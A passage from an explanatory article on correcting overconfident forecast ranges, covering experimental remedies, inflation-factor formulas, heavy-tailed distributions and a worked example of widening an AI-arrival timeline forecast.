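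Another method is to give people a range and ask them how likely it is to contain the true value. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), by Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin, reports that this almost eliminated the overconfidence seen when people produced the ranges themselves.

Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, explain the improvement by noting that people recall only a few similar cases. Suppose someone estimates Burma's population by recalling four other Asian countries. A 50% range taken from those four populations will contain the true value only about 34% of the time. But if someone else proposes a range of 25 to 60 million, the person can count how many of the four populations fall inside it. If one does, they would estimate a 25% chance that Burma's does too. This estimate is crude,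 but proportions from small samples are about right on average.

Winman, Hansson and Juslin developed a procedure in which a person judges the probability that a proposed range contains the true value, and the range then widens or narrows until that judgment matches the target, such as 90%. Haran and colleagues note that the improvement in calibration disappeared when people went back to producing ranges in the ordinary way.

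The four-step question combines several of these ideas by asking experts for the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and finally the probability that their range contains the truth. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested it in three studies, each with 21 to 34 experts in public health or ecology. The experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time. In two of the studies, the question seemed to work better than a three-step version, but the size of the advantage was very uncertain.

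It seems to matter little whether people give their bounds or their best guess first. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins et al., 2020) found that people were no better calibrated when they gave their bounds first.

When experts choose their own probabilities, someone has to convert their ranges to a common level. *Assessing the Risk of a Canine Rabies Incursion in Northern Australia* used the four-step question to estimate quantities such as the number of dogs on visiting boats, and converted the experts' ranges to 80% with a linear rule. This rule makes a 60% range 80/60, or 1.33, times as wide. If errors are normally distributed, the range should become 1.5 times as wide, so the rule leaves it too narrow.

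None of these methods replaces feedback. Hammitt and Shlyakhter note that weather forecasters, who make many similar forecasts and soon learn the results, are well calibrated. Experience alone doesn't have this effect. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, found that people become more certain that they know the truth as they age, at least when they express that certainty as probabilities. AI forecasters can get quick feedback on their forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, but not on their forecasts of events decades away.

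### Calculating an inflation factor

Once a range exists, its width can be corrected if the coverage of similar ranges is known. Suppose a forecaster's 90% ranges contain the truth half the time, and the errors are normal with no directional bias. A calibrated 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the median, but a range with 50% coverage extends only 0.674. The forecaster should therefore multiply the width by 1.645/0.674, or about 2.4. In general,

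inflation factor = *z*(stated probability) / *z*(actual coverage),

where *z*(*p*) is the number of standard deviations either side of the median that contain a share *p* of a normal distribution.

The table applies this formula to the experiments above. It shows how much correction ordinary ranges needed and how much they still needed after each remedy.

| Remedy | Stated probability | Coverage before and after | Factor before and after |
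|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds, Soll and Klayman | 80% | 39%, 57% | 2.5, 1.6 |
| SPIES, Pittsburgh temperatures | 90% | 74%, 88% | 1.5, 1.0 |
| SPIES, Washington temperatures | 90% | 29%, 74% | 4.4, 1.5 |
| SPIES, election years | 90% | 54%, 77% | 2.2, 1.4 |
| Four-step question | 80% | no direct comparison, 68% | unknown, 1.3 |

Anyone who applies a factor therefore needs to know how the forecaster produced the range. Multiplying by 2.2 would suit the ordinary ranges for election years but would make the SPIES ranges too wide.

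How much to widen a range also depends on its stated probability. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that 50% ranges typically contain the true value 25 to 45% of the time, which implies widening them by a factor of 1.1 to 2.1. But Mandel and colleagues cite an experiment by Budescu and Du in which 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right, and 50% ranges were already too wide, so doubling the 50% ranges would have made them worse.

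### Why heavy tails need a different shape

Yaniv and Foster's 95% ranges had 43% coverage, so the formula gives a widening factor of 3.5. But the median participant needed a factor of 17, and nobody needed less than 5.

The formula fails here because it predicts the size of the worst errors from the coverage of the original ranges, assuming a normal distribution. Each person answered 42 questions, so 95% coverage allows only two misses, and the third-largest error determines the factor. For someone who needed a factor of 17, that error was about 8.5 times the width of the original range.

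The heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution predicts these results much better. If errors follow this distribution and 43% of them fall inside the original ranges, the ranges would have to be 16 times as wide to cover 95% of errors. About 4% of errors would be more than ten times the original range's width from its midpoint, compared with 5.5% in Yaniv and Foster's data.

Shlyakhter's compound distribution can also be used to calculate a widening factor. Its parameter *u* is about 1 for physical measurements and 3 for energy projections. With *u* = 1, 95% of errors fall within about 3.8 stated standard deviations, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution, so a 95% range would need to be about twice as wide (3.8/1.96). Siegrist, Ferson and Finkel report in *Factoring out bias and overconfidence* that Shlyakhter suggested automatically widening 95% ranges in science by this factor.

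The next table gives the factors for other probabilities. It assumes that the forecaster originally stated a normal distribution.

| Stated probability | *u* = 1 | *u* = 3 | Cauchy, matched to Yaniv and Foster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| 95% | 2.0 | 4.1 | 16 |

With *u* = 1, multiplying the widths of all four ranges by about 2 works reasonably well. In the Cauchy case, no single factor works well for all four. Multiplying every width by 5.9 corrects the 80% range, but the 50% range then contains 65% of outcomes and the 95% range contains only 87%.

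A forecaster who expects heavy tails should therefore change the shape of the distribution, so that the outer ranges widen more than the inner ones. One way is to give 80% weight to the original distribution and 20% to a second one with the same median and four times the width. If the original is normal, this widens the 50% range by about 20% and the 80% range by 35%, but more than doubles the 95% range. The 20% weight is the probability that the original forecast is much less reliable than it looks.

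### Widening a timeline forecast

Suppose a forecaster's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the arrival of an AI system are 2, 5 and 12 years from now. Doubling the distances from the median on an ordinary scale would put the 10th percentile at 5 − 2 × 3 = −1, a year in the past. On a logarithmic scale, the distances are ratios, and doubling a distance squares the ratio:

- The 10th percentile is 2.5 times sooner than the median. It becomes 2.5², or 6.25, times sooner, which is 0.8 years.
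- The median stays at 5 years.
- The 90th percentile is 2.4 times later than the median. It becomes 2.4², or 5.76, times later, which is about 29 years.

The original forecast is close to a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of 2. One year is a fifth of the median, or 2.3 standard deviations below it, so the probability of arrival within one year is about 1%. After the doubling, one standard deviation is a factor of 4. One year is then 1.16 standard deviations below the median, and the probability rises to about 12%.

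| Time until arrival | Original forecast | After doubling the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 1% | 12% |
| 1 to 2 years | 9% | 14% |
| 2 to 5 years | 40% | 24% |
| 5 to 12 years | 40% | 24% |
| 12 to 20 years | 8% | 10% |
| Over 20 years | 2% | 16% |

The probability of arrival between 2 and 12 years from now falls from 80% to 48%, with half of the difference moving to earlier dates and half to later ones. Greater uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to expect a late arrival. Someone who thinks the forecaster is overconfident, but has no reason to think the median is wrong, should give arrival next year a much higher probability than the original forecast does.

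### Objections to a fixed correction

Applying an inflation factor makes sense only if the range has not already been corrected. Forecasters who know about overprecision may have widened their ranges before publishing them, and widening them again could make them far too wide. Brendan Halstead, for example, had already adjusted his model's output because he thought it was overconfident.

In 2025, the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested that forecasters deliberately start with a range that tends to be too narrow, by making a guess and adding bounds that seem reasonable, without thinking hard about probabilities. If such ranges normally contain the true value 33% of the time, multiplying the width by about 1.5 gives a 50% range. Tripling the 50% range gives a 95% range. For positive quantities, Gelman recommended doing all of this on a logarithmic scale. Starting with an uncorrected range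 ensures that the forecaster corrects for overconfidence only once.

Gelman called this a way into the problem and not exactly a solution. His only worked example could not show whether widening helps, because the original range already contained the answer. The psychologist Jon Baron replied that overprecision is a psychological problem that no mathematical method will fix consistently, although some psychological techniques might help a lot. The experiments partly support Baron's view. The factor by which ordinary ranges needed to be widened varied from 1.5 to 4.4 between SPIES experiments, and changing the question often helped. But the remedies usually left some overprecision, so there is still a case for a modest numerical correction.

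Routine corrections can also change how forecasters behave. Siegrist and colleagues warn that when analysts discount biased estimates, the people who supply them may exaggerate more. In their traffic-light analogy, if engineers delay the green because some drivers run the red, aggressive drivers learn that they have extra time and run it later. Forecasters who expect readers to double their ranges might similarly make them narrower. Siegrist and colleagues propose checking past estimates against outcomes, so that the correction is based on a record rather than guesses about motives.

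AI forecasters have only a short track record, so most widening factors have to come from other fields. For 80% ranges, results from physics suggest a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, laboratory studies that ask for each bound separately suggest 1.6, and energy projections suggest 3.3. The AI Digest survey, where 77% of the 80% ranges contained the true value, implies a factor of only 1.07. If its participants had doubled the width of their ranges, about 98% would have contained the true value, assuming normally distributed errors. If people give narrow ranges because they want to be informative, as Dorst and Mandelkern argue, a factor measured in a trivia quiz may not apply to a report whose authors have thought carefully about probabilities.

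Widening can also hide a directional bias. Suppose a forecaster's medians are typically twice as late as they should be, and the errors vary around that bias with a standard deviation of a factor of 2. The forecaster's 80% ranges are the right width for that variation, but they contain the outcome only 60% of the time. Someone who thought the ranges were too narrow could multiply their widths by 1.5, which would raise coverage to just over 80% and appear to fix the problem. But the medians would still be twice as late as they should be, and in almost all of the misses the event would still happen before the range began. Moving the forecasts earlier would restore 80% coverage without widening the ranges.

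Siegrist and colleagues propose combining a forecast with the whole distribution of past errors, which shows both which way to move the forecast and how much to widen its range. Their example is doctors' predictions of how long terminally ill patients will live, which were too long by a factor of about 5.3 on average. But the method needs many past errors. With only a dozen, a 95% confidence band around their cumulative distribution extends almost 40 percentage points either way. Moving the forecast's centre is also risky when the record is short, since it made most of Kaack and colleagues' energy forecasts worse.

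Evidence may also rule out one end of the widened range. In the timeline example, suppose the system needs a data centre that will take at least a year to build. The 12% chance of arrival within a year then moves to later dates. Spreading it over them in proportion to their probability raises the 10th percentile from 0.8 to 1.6 years, the median from 5 to 6.2 and the 90th percentile from 29 to 33. Cotra made a similar adjustment by excluding compute requirements below 10²³ FLOP. Forecasters should be cautious with such exclusions, because being too sure that something is impossible is itself overprecision.

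Ranges that are too wide are also miscalibrated and can be useless for decisions. Applying the factor of 3.3 from energy projections to the timeline example gives an 80% range from three months to 90 years. If the original range was accurate, widening it discards information the forecaster had.

The interval score measures how bad each kind of mistake is, with lower scores being better. The table gives the expected score of an 80% range, in units of the stated standard deviation, assuming normal errors.

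| Inflation factor | Score if the original width was right | Score if it should have been doubled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| 1.5 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 6.1 |

Doubling a range that was already accurate worsens the score about as much as failing to double one that was too narrow. If a reader thinks the two cases are equally likely, widening the range by a factor of 1.5 gives a better expected score than leaving it alone or doubling it.
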